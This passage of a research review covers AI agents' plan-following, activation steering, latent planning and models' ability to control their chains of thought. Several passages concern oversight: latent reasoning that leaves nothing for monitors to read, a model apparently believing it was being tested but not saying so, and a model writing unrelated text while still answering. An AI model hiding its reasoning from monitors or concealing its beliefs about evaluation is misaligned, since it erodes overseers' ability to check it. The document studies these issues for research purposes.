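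Search did best on ALFWorld, but it had the advantage of several attempts per task. DeepSeek-V4 wrote an average of 3.3 alternative plans per task and tried each one from the beginning. Giving it three plain ReAct attempts with the same judge raised success from 44.0% to 52.6%, which closed about a fifth of the gap between ReAct and search (91.8%). For Qwen3.6, three attempts raised success from 53.5% to 66.4% and closed about half of the gap to search (79.6%). Even with a perfect judge, DeepSeek-V4's three ReAct attempts would have reached only 60.0%, so repeating the same method can't explain search's result.

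Trying different plans may explain much more of search's advantage. If three ReAct attempts each had a 44% chance of success and failed independently, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.56³ ≈ 82% of tasks. The actual figure was 60%, so ReAct tended to fail on the same tasks every time. Search deliberately varies its attempts. If its failures were independent and its judge made no mistakes, it would need a success rate of only about 53% per attempt to reach 91.8%, since 1 − 0.47^3.3 ≈ 0.92. In practice the failures probably overlap and the judge errs, so the rate per attempt must have been higher. But the comparison can't show how much of search's advantage comes from better attempts and how much from more varied ones.

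Other kinds of plan avoid this problem because they don't restart the whole task. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 reached 84.0% with enforced hierarchical plans, 63.3% with sequential plans and 55.6% with predefined plans, so large gains are evidently possible without repeated attempts. The predefined plans are the closest test of whether sticking to a list helps, and they beat a ReAct agent that had a plan by only about eight points on ALFWorld and one point on SWE-bench. Besides enforcing an order, the hierarchical method calls the model more often, gives parts of the task to separate workers and usually uses more tokens.

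The hierarchical agents also succeeded without finishing their plans, so completing the whole plan isn't what made the method work. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 solved 84% of tasks but completed every step of its hierarchical plan on 37%. On SWE-bench, hierarchical plans averaged nearly 14 steps and the agent completed about two, but they were still the most successful kind of plan.

Better-looking plans did not lead to more success either. A language model graded the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing the results. The plans that DeepSeek-V4 wrote for the ReAct loop scored 2.84, among the highest, and led to 48% success. The plans it wrote for search scored 2.53 and led to over 90% success. Within each method, the correlation between a plan's grade and success was at most 0.18.

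The models were poor at choosing the right kind of plan for a task. Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks 5,000 times, which preserved how often it chose each kind of plan but removed any connection between the choice and the task. The real choices did no better than the shuffled ones for any model on any collection. Letting DeepSeek-V4 reason before it chose lowered its ALFWorld result from 72.1% to 65.6%. Giving it eight examples of tasks matched with suitable plans raised the result to 81.2%, still below the 91.8% it would have reached by always choosing search.

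### How long a plan keeps its influence

An agent may also drift from its plan because the plan stops affecting it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, a report by one such system's developers, says that instructions given at the start of a long session work for the first few turns and then lose influence, though they remain in the context. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for this effect inside the network.

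They had Llama-3.1-70B play 80 ALFWorld tasks. Before its second action, a message asked the model to list the actions it would take, and the model replied with a plan. The researchers then prepared a copy of the history with the same thoughts, actions and observations but without the request and the plan. They ran the model on both versions and recorded its internal activity just before each action. If h_A is the activity with the plan in the history and h_B the activity without it, the difference between them is

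1 − cos(h_A, h_B),

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

Averaged over 15 layers, the difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068. The drop was about the same across task types and plan lengths.

This is weaker evidence of fading than it seems. At the first action, the plan is the latest thing in one history and missing from the other, and almost any exchange in that position would change the network's activity. By the second action, both histories end with the same thought, action and observation, so the two states would become more alike even if the model were still using the plan. The shared thought can also repeat part of the plan, such as that the agent should now heat the tomato, and then the history without the plan still contains that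 part. The plan makes one history longer too, which shifts the position of every later token. Mehta and Datta point out these problems themselves, and say that isolating the effect of the plan's content would take controls such as filler text of the same length or a plan with its steps shuffled.

The pattern didn't hold for Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on, where the difference grew over the run to about 0.13. The test used only 15 tasks, with longer runs, so it isn't clear whether the model, its reasoning or the length of the runs caused the increase.

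Mehta and Datta also looked at 31 runs in which another model judged that the agent had departed from its plan. In 74% of them, the difference dropped below 0.05 before the first departure, on average about four steps earlier. But the difference shrank in Llama's runs generally, so one would expect a low value before a departure even if the two were unrelated. Comparing these runs with ones that kept to the plan would be more informative.

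A separate experiment tested what happens when an agent really loses its history. Programs that run agents often delete or summarise old messages to save space. Llama-3.1-70B attempted 30 ALFWorld tasks five times under each of four conditions:

| What stayed in the context | Successful runs out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 85 (56.7%) |
| Basic instructions and the last four messages | 33 (22.0%) |
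| The same, plus the plan | 31 (20.7%) |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 37 (24.7%) |

Deleting old messages clearly made the agent do worse, and keeping the plan didn't make up for it. The deleted messages also contained everything the agent had seen and done. An agent with no record of which cupboards it has searched will search them again, however good its plan is. The experiment had no condition that removed only the plan, so it doesn't show how much the plan itself helped. The small differences between the three shortened versions could easily be due to chance. The researchers didn't keep the results for individual tasks, so they couldn't estimate the uncertainty properly.

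### Reminders

The evidence is mixed on whether repeating the plan helps if its influence fades. In *From Plan to Action*, reminders every five steps raised success for all four models. Compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others, so the reminders can't have worked only by making agents follow the plan more closely. Liu and colleagues think the reminders kept agents from getting sidetracked, for example by exploring unrelated directories. Mehta and Datta repeatedly put the plan back into the context on 30 ALFWorld tasks and found no benefit. The versions they compared differed by at most one solved task.

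The coding plan was a general procedure, which remains good advice throughout a long job as file contents and error messages accumulate. The household plan was a list of specific actions that the model wrote after it had seen very little. By the time of a later reminder, the agent might already have carried out half of the list or discovered that an object was somewhere else, so repeating the list could hurt as much as it helped.

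*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a more selective approach, in which a program watches for eight situations and adds a short reminder only when one occurs. These situations include an agent stopping with items left on its to-do list, failing to act on an approved plan, or reading five or more files in a row. The developers found that agents complied more often when the reminder appeared as a user message rather than a system message. They had rejected repeating all the instructions every few turns because this uses tokens on instructions the agent doesn't need at that moment.

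### Departures that do harm

In a later paper, *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's departures according to their likely consequences. Their system, LivePlan, blocks an action if the agent is about to edit code before locating the fault, submit without a patch, or submit a patch it hasn't tested. It also blocks actions and thoughts that repeat in a loop. It responds to other behaviour only with advice. An agent that spends a long time reading files may be lost, or it may need the information for a repair that affects several places, so LivePlan lets it continue.

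LivePlan uses fixed rules, rather than a language model, to determine when to step in. A stronger model then usually suggests a next step. On SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan raised the success rate of DeepSeek-V3 from 21.8% to 34.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 13.2% to 28.4%, and MiniMax-M2.5 from 52.5% to 58.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, the gains were between 5 and 11 points.

Much of this improvement probably comes from the stronger model's knowledge of programming. With only standard messages, which contain nothing specific to the problem, the gains on SWE-bench Pro were 3.2, 5.8 and 1.7 points. These gains better estimate the benefit of holding an agent to a sound procedure, though the messages also dealt with loops and delays. Timing also mattered, as success was 2 to 5 points lower than with the full system when the stronger model gave advice every five steps instead of when the rules triggered it.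 In one such run, the agent had just opened the faulty code when the adviser wrongly concluded that it hadn't found the fault and told it to keep exploring. By the time the adviser suggested a patch, the agent had decided to stop.

Replacing the whole plan was riskier. The researchers tested SAGE, a method in which the stronger model reads a finished attempt and writes a new plan for the next one. SAGE raised Gemini's success by 5 points but lowered the other two models' success by 2 to 3 points. In one case, Gemini had already solved the problem on its own. Under the new plan, it had to write a class in a file that did not exist. Gemini spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended without a patch. It would have scored better on the task but worse on compliance if it had dropped the plan once it found that the file was missing.

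Newer models also have trouble getting back on course. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests agents on long tasks with a large collection of tools. It classifies a failure as "irrecoverable drift" when an agent makes some progress, then leaves every known route to the solution and doesn't return. This accounted for 72.4% of GPT-5.4's classified failures and 71.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. A single unproductive tool call was often enough to start the drift. The classification compares the agent's actions with routes that work, not with its own plan, so an agent counts as drifting if it faithfully carries out a bad plan but not if it abandons that plan for a working route.

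## Planning inside the network, and attempts to steer it there

An agent that departs from its written plan may be acting out of habit, or it may be working towards something it never wrote down. The Crafter agents that wrote fewer plans under a token penalty might have planned without writing the plan down, but nobody examined their internal activity. Researchers who have examined language models this way have found that the network sometimes prepares for a word before writing it, though the clearest cases span only a few words. People can change what a model writes by altering its internal activity, but so far this has worked better on habits such as double-checking than on anything like a plan of action.

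### A rhyme chosen in advance

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, components representing "rabbit" were already active in the network. When the researchers suppressed these, the model ended much more often on other words, and the start of the line changed to suit them, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme, by inserting that word into the network's activity.

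Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, which outsiders can't reproduce. Anthropic has since shown the same effect in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The model completed a line about a soldier marching into the night with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the representation of "fight" with that of "light" before the model wrote the line, it wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", changing the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

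### Choosing between "a" and "an"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested open models on a much simpler task. They call implicit planning "latent planning" and set two conditions for it. The network must contain a representation of a later word that causes the model to write that word (forward planning), and the same representation must cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word (backward planning).

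Being able to predict the later word from the network's activity is not enough to show that the model is planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, an observer can predict the next few numbers even if the model has planned nothing. Forward planning alone is not enough either. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

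Their main test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the model has to choose the article before it writes the noun. "A" is more common in English, so a model that hasn't worked out the noun will tend to write "a". The researchers tested five Qwen3 models, all of which got "a" right more than 80% of the time. They differed on "an":

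| Model size (parameters) | Sentences that need "an" | Features for the coming noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always wrote "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes right, more often in the larger model | Far fewer active when the model was wrong |
| 14 billion | Right more than 80% of the time | Many active, whether the model was right or wrong |

The "features" in the last column come from transcoders, separate networks that imitate one part of each layer with only a few components active at a time. Most features respond to a single concept, such as accounting, so people can label them.

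To test whether these features cause the choice, Hanna and Ameisen switched them off in sentences that a model had completed correctly, which made the model less likely to write "an". They also multiplied the features' activity by five in sentences where a model had failed, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. This worked even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect on sentences that need "a", and boosting random features didn't help.

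The feature for "accountant" makes "an" more likely mostly through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". When the researchers boosted it while holding the rest of the network's features fixed, the effect was much weaker, so it's unlikely that the feature promotes "an" simply because the two words often occur together. The model is also unlikely to be just treating "an accountant" as a single unit, because the results were similar for sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where it has to choose "is" before writing "1". The smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

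This is good evidence that the 14-billion-parameter model prepares for the word after next, but not that it makes longer plans. The ability may not extend even to similar tasks. A Spanish version, in which the model had to choose between "el" and "la", was less successful.

### Whether open models plan their rhymes

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in rhyming couplets, which require it over a longer distance. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line break became active, and the network retrieved the sound it had to match from the first line.

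The researchers also tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they reversed and tripled the activity of the features for the original sound and added features for a different sound at seven times their usual activity. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words leading up to it changed too. But the changed words did not make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and had the models fill it in again under the same intervention, the models produced the new rhyme no more often after the altered line than after the original one. Without the intervention, they went back to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of the altered lines.

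Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed the activity at a single word, usually the last word of the first line, and most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. In one case, this changed Gemma 2 9B's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model complete its own second line. Every model filled in a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the line had led up to it. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models with at least one billion parameters.

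Both studies include Qwen3 models, so they probably disagree mostly because their tests differ. Altering the end of the first line can change the rhyme even if the model doesn't plan, because a model that looks up the sound only as it nears the end of the second line would still find the altered sound. Beating chance is also a lower standard than preparing for a new rhyme better than the original line does. Together, the results suggest that small models fit their lines somewhat to the rhyme but rarely choose a word and build the whole line around it.

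Hanna and Ameisen did find some planning over short phrases. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", became active shortly before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features in ordinary stories, larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that led up to the word. The effect depended heavily on the strength of the boost.

### Reasoning steps that the model doesn't write

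Planning usually takes several dependent steps, and larger models can carry out some of these without writing them down. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude has to identify a spider before it can answer 8. Anthropic's researchers detected "spider" in the network's activity, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates, for each word in the vocabulary, how strongly the current activity pushes the model toward saying that word now or later. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activity, the answer changed to 6.

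Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Longer chains are also possible. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens picked up 21, 42 and 49 at successively higher layers.

One example comes close to steering a decision. Claude saw a series of past choices between A and B, the last of which was A, and a report that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. Before Claude chose, the lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch". Swapping these strategies between the happy and sad cases reversed the choice in both.

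The number of planning steps a model can carry out in a single run of the network depends on how it learned them. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) trained each model on planning problems of one fixed depth and gave it a learning signal only when it got every hidden step right. Both small transformers and large pretrained models discovered deeper strategies than earlier work had suggested, but they fell far short of models also trained on shallower problems. According to the paper, such training had brought even small models to near-perfect results on at least 15 hidden steps in earlier research. The limit therefore seems to depend more on what models discover during training than on the number of layers.

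### Steering a model towards or away from doubt

The changes to planned rhymes are examples of activation steering. A program adds a multiple of a fixed direction v to the network's activity h at a chosen layer:

h ← h + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the activity the opposite way. A common way to find v is to collect examples of two kinds and subtract one average from the other:

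v = (average h in the first kind) − (average h in the second kind).

In a real model, the activity h has thousands of numbers, but suppose it had only two, with averages of (3, 1) when the model is confident and (1, 2) when it is not. Then v is (2, −1), and steering with α = 0.5 changes h from (4, 4) to (5, 3.5).

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, applied this method to models' habit of rechecking answers. They tested Olmo 3, Qwen3 and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, each with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and general knowledge. The models proposed an answer about eight times per problem on average, but in about 87% of attempts they proposed the same answer every time.

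The researchers stopped the models after some of these proposals and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 9. They took the difference between the models' average activity at 100 high ratings and at 100 low ratings as a direction, v. Adding v after a proposal, and continuing to add it while the model wrote, shortened the rest of the response by an average of 1,323 tokens and about four proposals. Subtracting v lengthened it by 2,511 tokens and almost five proposals. Accuracy changed little at the steering strengths they selected.

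In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will come. The researchers therefore also steered whole responses, using a low strength of α = 0.1, either from the first token or only after 5,000 tokens:

| Model | Length, from the start | Accuracy, from the start | Length, after 5,000 tokens | Accuracy, after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | −15.2% | −2.3 points | −7.1% | −0.7 points |
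| Qwen3 | −8.4% | −0.4 points | −3.0% | +0.4 points |
| Qwen trained on R1's reasoning | −20.0% | −1.2 points | −10.4% | −0.7 points |

Steering from the start reduced accuracy most on hard problems. Olmo's accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, although the size of that drop is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model became too confident at early steps where going back would have helped. Much stronger steering broke the reasoning altogether, and the models typically kept writing until they reached the length limit without giving an answer.

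Other researchers have steered similar behaviors. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports directions in two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models that make them backtrack, express uncertainty or test examples more or less often. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a direction in a base model and used it to trigger backtracking in the version later trained to reason at length. Reasoning training apparently repurposed an existing representation, since the direction did more than make words such as "wait" more likely.

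Each of these directions strengthens or weakens a habit. A person could use them to make a model check its work more often, but not to tell it which approach to try next.

### Why unwritten plans are hard to direct

A person can edit a written plan by deleting or reordering its steps. Researchers have found representations of a coming word, an intermediate result or a simple strategy inside the network, but not a list of future actions that someone could edit in the same way. Large models may contain such lists in a form that current tools miss, or they may compute each action only as it comes up. That there is no internal plan to edit is therefore still a conjecture.

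Experiments show that a model can restore what someone has changed. In Hanna and Ameisen's couplets, the first line stayed in the context, so the model could retrieve the original rhyme once the steering stopped. An agent could likewise arrive at the same plan again, because its task and earlier observations stay in its context. This would be consistent with the finding that reasoning models usually recover when researchers insert errors into their text, but no one has tested it on an agent's unwritten plan.

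Steering one behaviour can also change others. Cheng and colleagues derived a steering direction from confidence ratings, but it affected backtracking, response length and how confidently the model worded its answers. This is useful if all of these need to change, but it makes correcting only one of them difficult.

Some evidence suggests that the relevant information is spread out. Cheng and colleagues built a second direction from the difference between final answers and answers that the model went on to recheck. It controlled backtracking about as well as the confidence direction, although the two were nearly at right angles (average cosine 0.028). In the models Hanna and Ameisen studied, separate features represented the vowel and the final consonant of a rhyme, and the mechanism for couplets differed from the one for "a" and "an". A method that works on one kind of planning may therefore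 fail on another.

However, a small part of the activity can carry most of the effect. Anthropic's researchers split a model's representation of an unspoken step, such as "China", into the part that the Jacobian lens can describe and the rest. The first part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. Spread-out information may still be a serious obstacle to steering long plans, but this is a guess based on much simpler cases.

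Even a representation that researchers can read clearly may have no influence on the behaviour they want to change. In another experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap nearly always changed answers about the language but had little effect on the continuation. The model apparently uses the same information by another route in well-practised tasks, so this kind of steering, too, could fail to change an agent's trained habits.

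Steering also requires access to the network's activity, which developers of closed models such as Claude don't normally give their users. Those users can still edit a plan in a prompt.

### Reasoning in continuous states

Some researchers have trained models to reason without written steps. The best-known method is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Coconut feeds the activity at the top of the network back in at the bottom instead of turning it into a token, so each step isn't limited to a single word. One state might therefore represent several possible next steps at once.

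Coconut first trains the model on ordinary written reasoning, then replaces the written steps with continuous states, a few at a time. The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On the GSM8K word problems, Coconut used about a third as many tokens as written reasoning (8.2 against 25.0, counting each continuous state as a token) but was less accurate (34.1% against 42.9%). On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of invented categories, it was more accurate (97.0% against 77.5%) and used fewer tokens (14.2 against 49.4).

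The gain on ProsQA seems to have come more from removing the written steps gradually during training than from planning in continuous states. Another method in the same comparison also removed the steps gradually but put nothing in their place, and it scored 98.2%. On GSM8K, the continuous states may have helped a little, since the method without them scored about 30%.

Geiping and colleagues later tried the idea at a larger scale in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). They trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces each token. The model did better on reasoning tests with more repetitions, up to a point. Unlike Coconut, it didn't need special examples of reasoning for training.

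Both methods move computation inside the network, where it leaves no readable text. A person can't delete a mistaken step from it, and a monitor can read only the answer and whatever else the model still writes. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that such models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words. Leading models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra still write a chain-of-thought.

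### How well people can read internal activity

Tools for translating a model's internal activity into words have improved quickly. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in *Circuits Updates* a version of the Jacobian lens that filters out some noise and more reliably finds the intermediate steps of unwritten reasoning. The original lens is limited mainly to concepts that the model can express in a single token, so it can show "switch" but not the details of a strategy.

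In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) produce whole descriptions instead. One copy of the model turns a piece of internal activity into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. It doesn't directly reward truthful or even understandable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Anthropic used them when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

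*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain-of-thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from explaining networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work with nearer-term uses. The company already runs monitors based on translating internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

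## Telling a model how to reason

Most people who use a language model can't alter its internal activity, but anyone can tell it in the prompt how to reason. In early 2026, reasoning models nearly always failed to follow such instructions, even ones as simple as avoiding a word, though at least one model usually followed the same kind of instruction in its final answers. By September, an OpenAI model followed instructions about its reasoning more than half the time when that reasoning was about a thousand tokens long.

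### A word the model must not write

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) introduced a test called CoT-Control ("CoT" stands for chain-of-thought). Each task combines a problem from an existing test with one instruction about the reasoning. For example, a model might have to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. The test has over 13,000 tasks, and the problems include hard academic questions, tool-calling tasks and the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

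Some instructions ban one or more words relevant to the problem. Some require additions, such as a given sentence at the start and end of the reasoning, or the word "meow" between words. Others set a style, such as all lowercase or alternating capital and lowercase letters. One tells the model to think about anything except the question it has to answer.

The score is the percentage of responses in which the reasoning obeys the instruction, with no partial credit. A single capital letter breaks the lowercase rule, and the original scoring also penalized synonyms of a banned word.

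OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, a summary by four of the study's researchers, reports scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for 13 models. In a follow-up, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) reports scores of 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2.

In the study as first released in March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. The abstract of the ICML conference version gives 5% for the reasoning, on "instructions like" the one about chromosomes. The 2.7% figure has no such restriction and appears to be an average over the whole test. The wording of the abstract fits two readings of the 5%, which could be an average over word bans alone or a revised average over the whole test. With either figure, Claude obeyed far less often in its reasoning than in its answers.

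Length may account for part of that gap, because reasoning is often longer than the answer and gives the model more chances to slip. Suppose the model slips at a constant rate and gets through 61.9% of its answers without a mistake. In a text k times as long, it would succeed with probability

0.619ᵏ,

which falls to 2.7% when k is about 7.5. If Claude's reasoning were typically seven or eight times as long as its answers, occasional slips could produce the whole gap. But models often break the instruction from the first sentence, which an accumulation of small slips doesn't explain.

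### Size, length and reinforcement learning

In two families of open-weight models, larger models followed instructions about how to reason more often, though the gains shrank as size increased. Letting a model think for longer made it less likely to follow them, as the calculation above would predict.

Reinforcement learning had the largest reported effect. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model as it trained on mathematics, and found that its compliance fell by more than a factor of ten during training. They also found lower compliance after reasoning training in four model families. Such training often makes reasoning longer, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, so the added length may explain some of this decline.

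Compliance also tended to fall as problems got harder, and it was lower when the model needed its reasoning to answer correctly. This is a problem for agent designers, because the model is least likely to reason as instructed on hard tasks, where reasoning is most useful.

### Why models disobey

OpenAI wrote in March that it did not yet understand why compliance was so low. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, because in the experiments the models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. A lack of incentive doesn't explain much either, since telling models that someone was monitoring or evaluating their reasoning raised compliance by at most four percentage points.

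Poorly worded prompts are another possible cause. The researchers used a program to search for prompts that made models follow instructions more often. It found some, but the gains carried over poorly to instructions the search hadn't used, such as one to leave out the spaces between words. Better wording may therefore help a model follow one particular rule without making its reasoning easier to control in general.

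A more promising explanation is that models learn to follow instructions in their answers but not in their reasoning. If training rewards only the final answer, as it did for R1-Zero, a model receives no less reward for ignoring an instruction about its reasoning. This would explain why compliance falls as reinforcement learning goes on. It may also explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed such instructions more often than later Claude models. The researchers guess that the later models had more reinforcement learning, and that the older model's training may have put some direct pressure on its reasoning.

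But this explanation doesn't easily account for the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. One untested suggestion is that GPT-5.1 had learned to adapt how long it reasoned to the problem, and that this gave it more control over its reasoning in other ways.

The reasoning text may also be hard to change because the model is using it. A model that relies on written intermediate results can't stop reasoning about the question without losing them, and if a central term is banned, it must reword each step. This explanation fits the results on difficulty but is less convincing for rules about capital letters, since a calculation has the same steps in lowercase.

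Following instructions about how to reason may not be a single ability. Nishimura-Gasparian compared eleven open models and found that a model good at one kind of instruction was often good at similar ones, but with many exceptions. For example, success at one of the two instructions that require additions did little to predict success at the other. With only eleven models, we can't conclude much more.

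### Training models to obey

Nishimura-Gasparian also tested whether a small amount of training could make models follow instructions about their reasoning more often. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model first responded to prompts without any instruction about reasoning. The experimenters then edited its reasoning to follow an instruction and added that instruction to the prompt. Some edits were mechanical, such as capitalizing every letter, deleting the commas or adding a disclaimer at the end. For others, GPT-4.1 translated the reasoning into another language or shortened it to fit a word limit.

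The training instructions came from ReasonIF, a separate test of the same ability, so that CoT-Control could measure whether compliance carried over to new instructions. After training on only 240 examples, average compliance on 900 CoT-Control questions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, or from about 26 compliant responses per model to about 79. One instruction, to write in capitals, was very similar in both tests, but leaving it out reduced the average gain only from 5.9 points to 5.0.

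The GPT-OSS models improved more than the Qwen models. The largest gains were on instructions about letter case, banned words and required sentences. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B wrote that it should reason in French but didn't do it. After training, it did. Following an instruction could also disrupt the reasoning. When told to put "meow" between words, the untrained model wrote about doing so but never started, while the trained model wrote the meows but no coherent reasoning. Training had a mixed effect on accuracy across the tasks.

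Training made the models worse at keeping to a word limit, even though word limits were among the instructions they had practised. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B kept its reasoning under the required 43 words before training but not after.

Nishimura-Gasparian argues that so few examples probably brought out an ability the models already had, instead of teaching them a new one. That is plausible for something as simple as letter case. But the trained models still failed to follow the instructions more than nine times in ten, so the experiment shows little about how much such training could achieve. It also didn't cover agents that reason over many turns, where designers would most want the instructions to keep working.

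### The jump to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's later models obey much more often, although OpenAI had said that it was avoiding direct training pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, compares three models on pieces of reasoning of similar length:

| Model | Compliance in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
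| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These percentages cover only academic questions and one range of lengths, so they can't be compared directly with the March scores. GPT-5.5's 1.7%, for instance, doesn't show that it followed instructions less often than GPT-5.2. Astra's lead within the table is very large, and it holds across all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. Astra usually writes less than Sol at the same effort setting, so its thousand-token responses may come from harder questions or higher settings, which should lower its score if anything.

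In one example, a third of the particles flying towards a detector reach it before they decay, and the model has to work out how fast they would need to go for two thirds to arrive. The models were told to reason in alternating capital and small letters without mentioning the rule. GPT-5.5 discussed whether to obey, then solved the problem in ordinary writing. GPT-5.6 Sol also began by discussing the rule, then wrote a line of symbols instead of sentences. Astra obeyed from its first words, "SuRvIvAl PrObAbIlItY iS", and wrote out the whole calculation that way. All three models answered correctly.

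In another example, the models had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" without reasoning about the question. Both older models discussed the instruction and then wrote down a name. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, and still gave the right answer. This is weaker evidence of control over reasoning than the physics problem, where the text that complied with the instruction also contained the calculation. A model can recall a name without writing anything first, so Astra didn't need written reasoning to answer.

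### Effort settings and token budgets

An effort setting controls how much a model reasons. At higher effort, o1 succeeded more often on software problems and Astra did on visual puzzles, but in both cases the user could not influence which approaches the model considered.

The same effort setting can produce quite different amounts of reasoning in different models. OpenAI found that at medium effort, Astra writes much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often writes almost nothing before it answers. A designer who moves an agent from Sol to Astra without changing the setting may therefore lose much of the agent's written reasoning.

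A token budget limits the number of tokens the model can use, so it can guarantee a maximum length, which the word-limit instructions in Nishimura-Gasparian's experiment did not. But it can also cut the model off before it reaches a result.

Both GPT-OSS models also followed other instructions less reliably as their reasoning effort setting went up, and this remained broadly true after training. A designer who raises the effort to get better answers may have to accept reasoning that follows instructions less closely.

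### Writing part of the reasoning

Someone with access to the raw reasoning can write part of it and let the model continue, which guarantees that the chosen words appear. Users of the leading closed models normally lack this access, and they can't use activation steering either. In one CoT-Control task, GPT-OSS-120B was told to put a given sentence at the start and end of its reasoning, but left it out at the end. A simple program could insert the sentence in both places and score 100% without changing how the model solved the problem.

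Inserted text probably works best when the model can use it and has no strong reason to reject it. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup puzzles, when an intermediate result was replaced, Qwen3-4B usually gave the answer that matched the replacement. This is far more control than instructions gave over the models in the March study. But the models that von Recum and colleagues tested usually recovered from false facts inserted into their reasoning. A designer could therefore insert text to suggest a sensible next step, but can't rely on it to hold a model to an approach that conflicts with the model's own working.

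### Whether obedient reasoning is desirable

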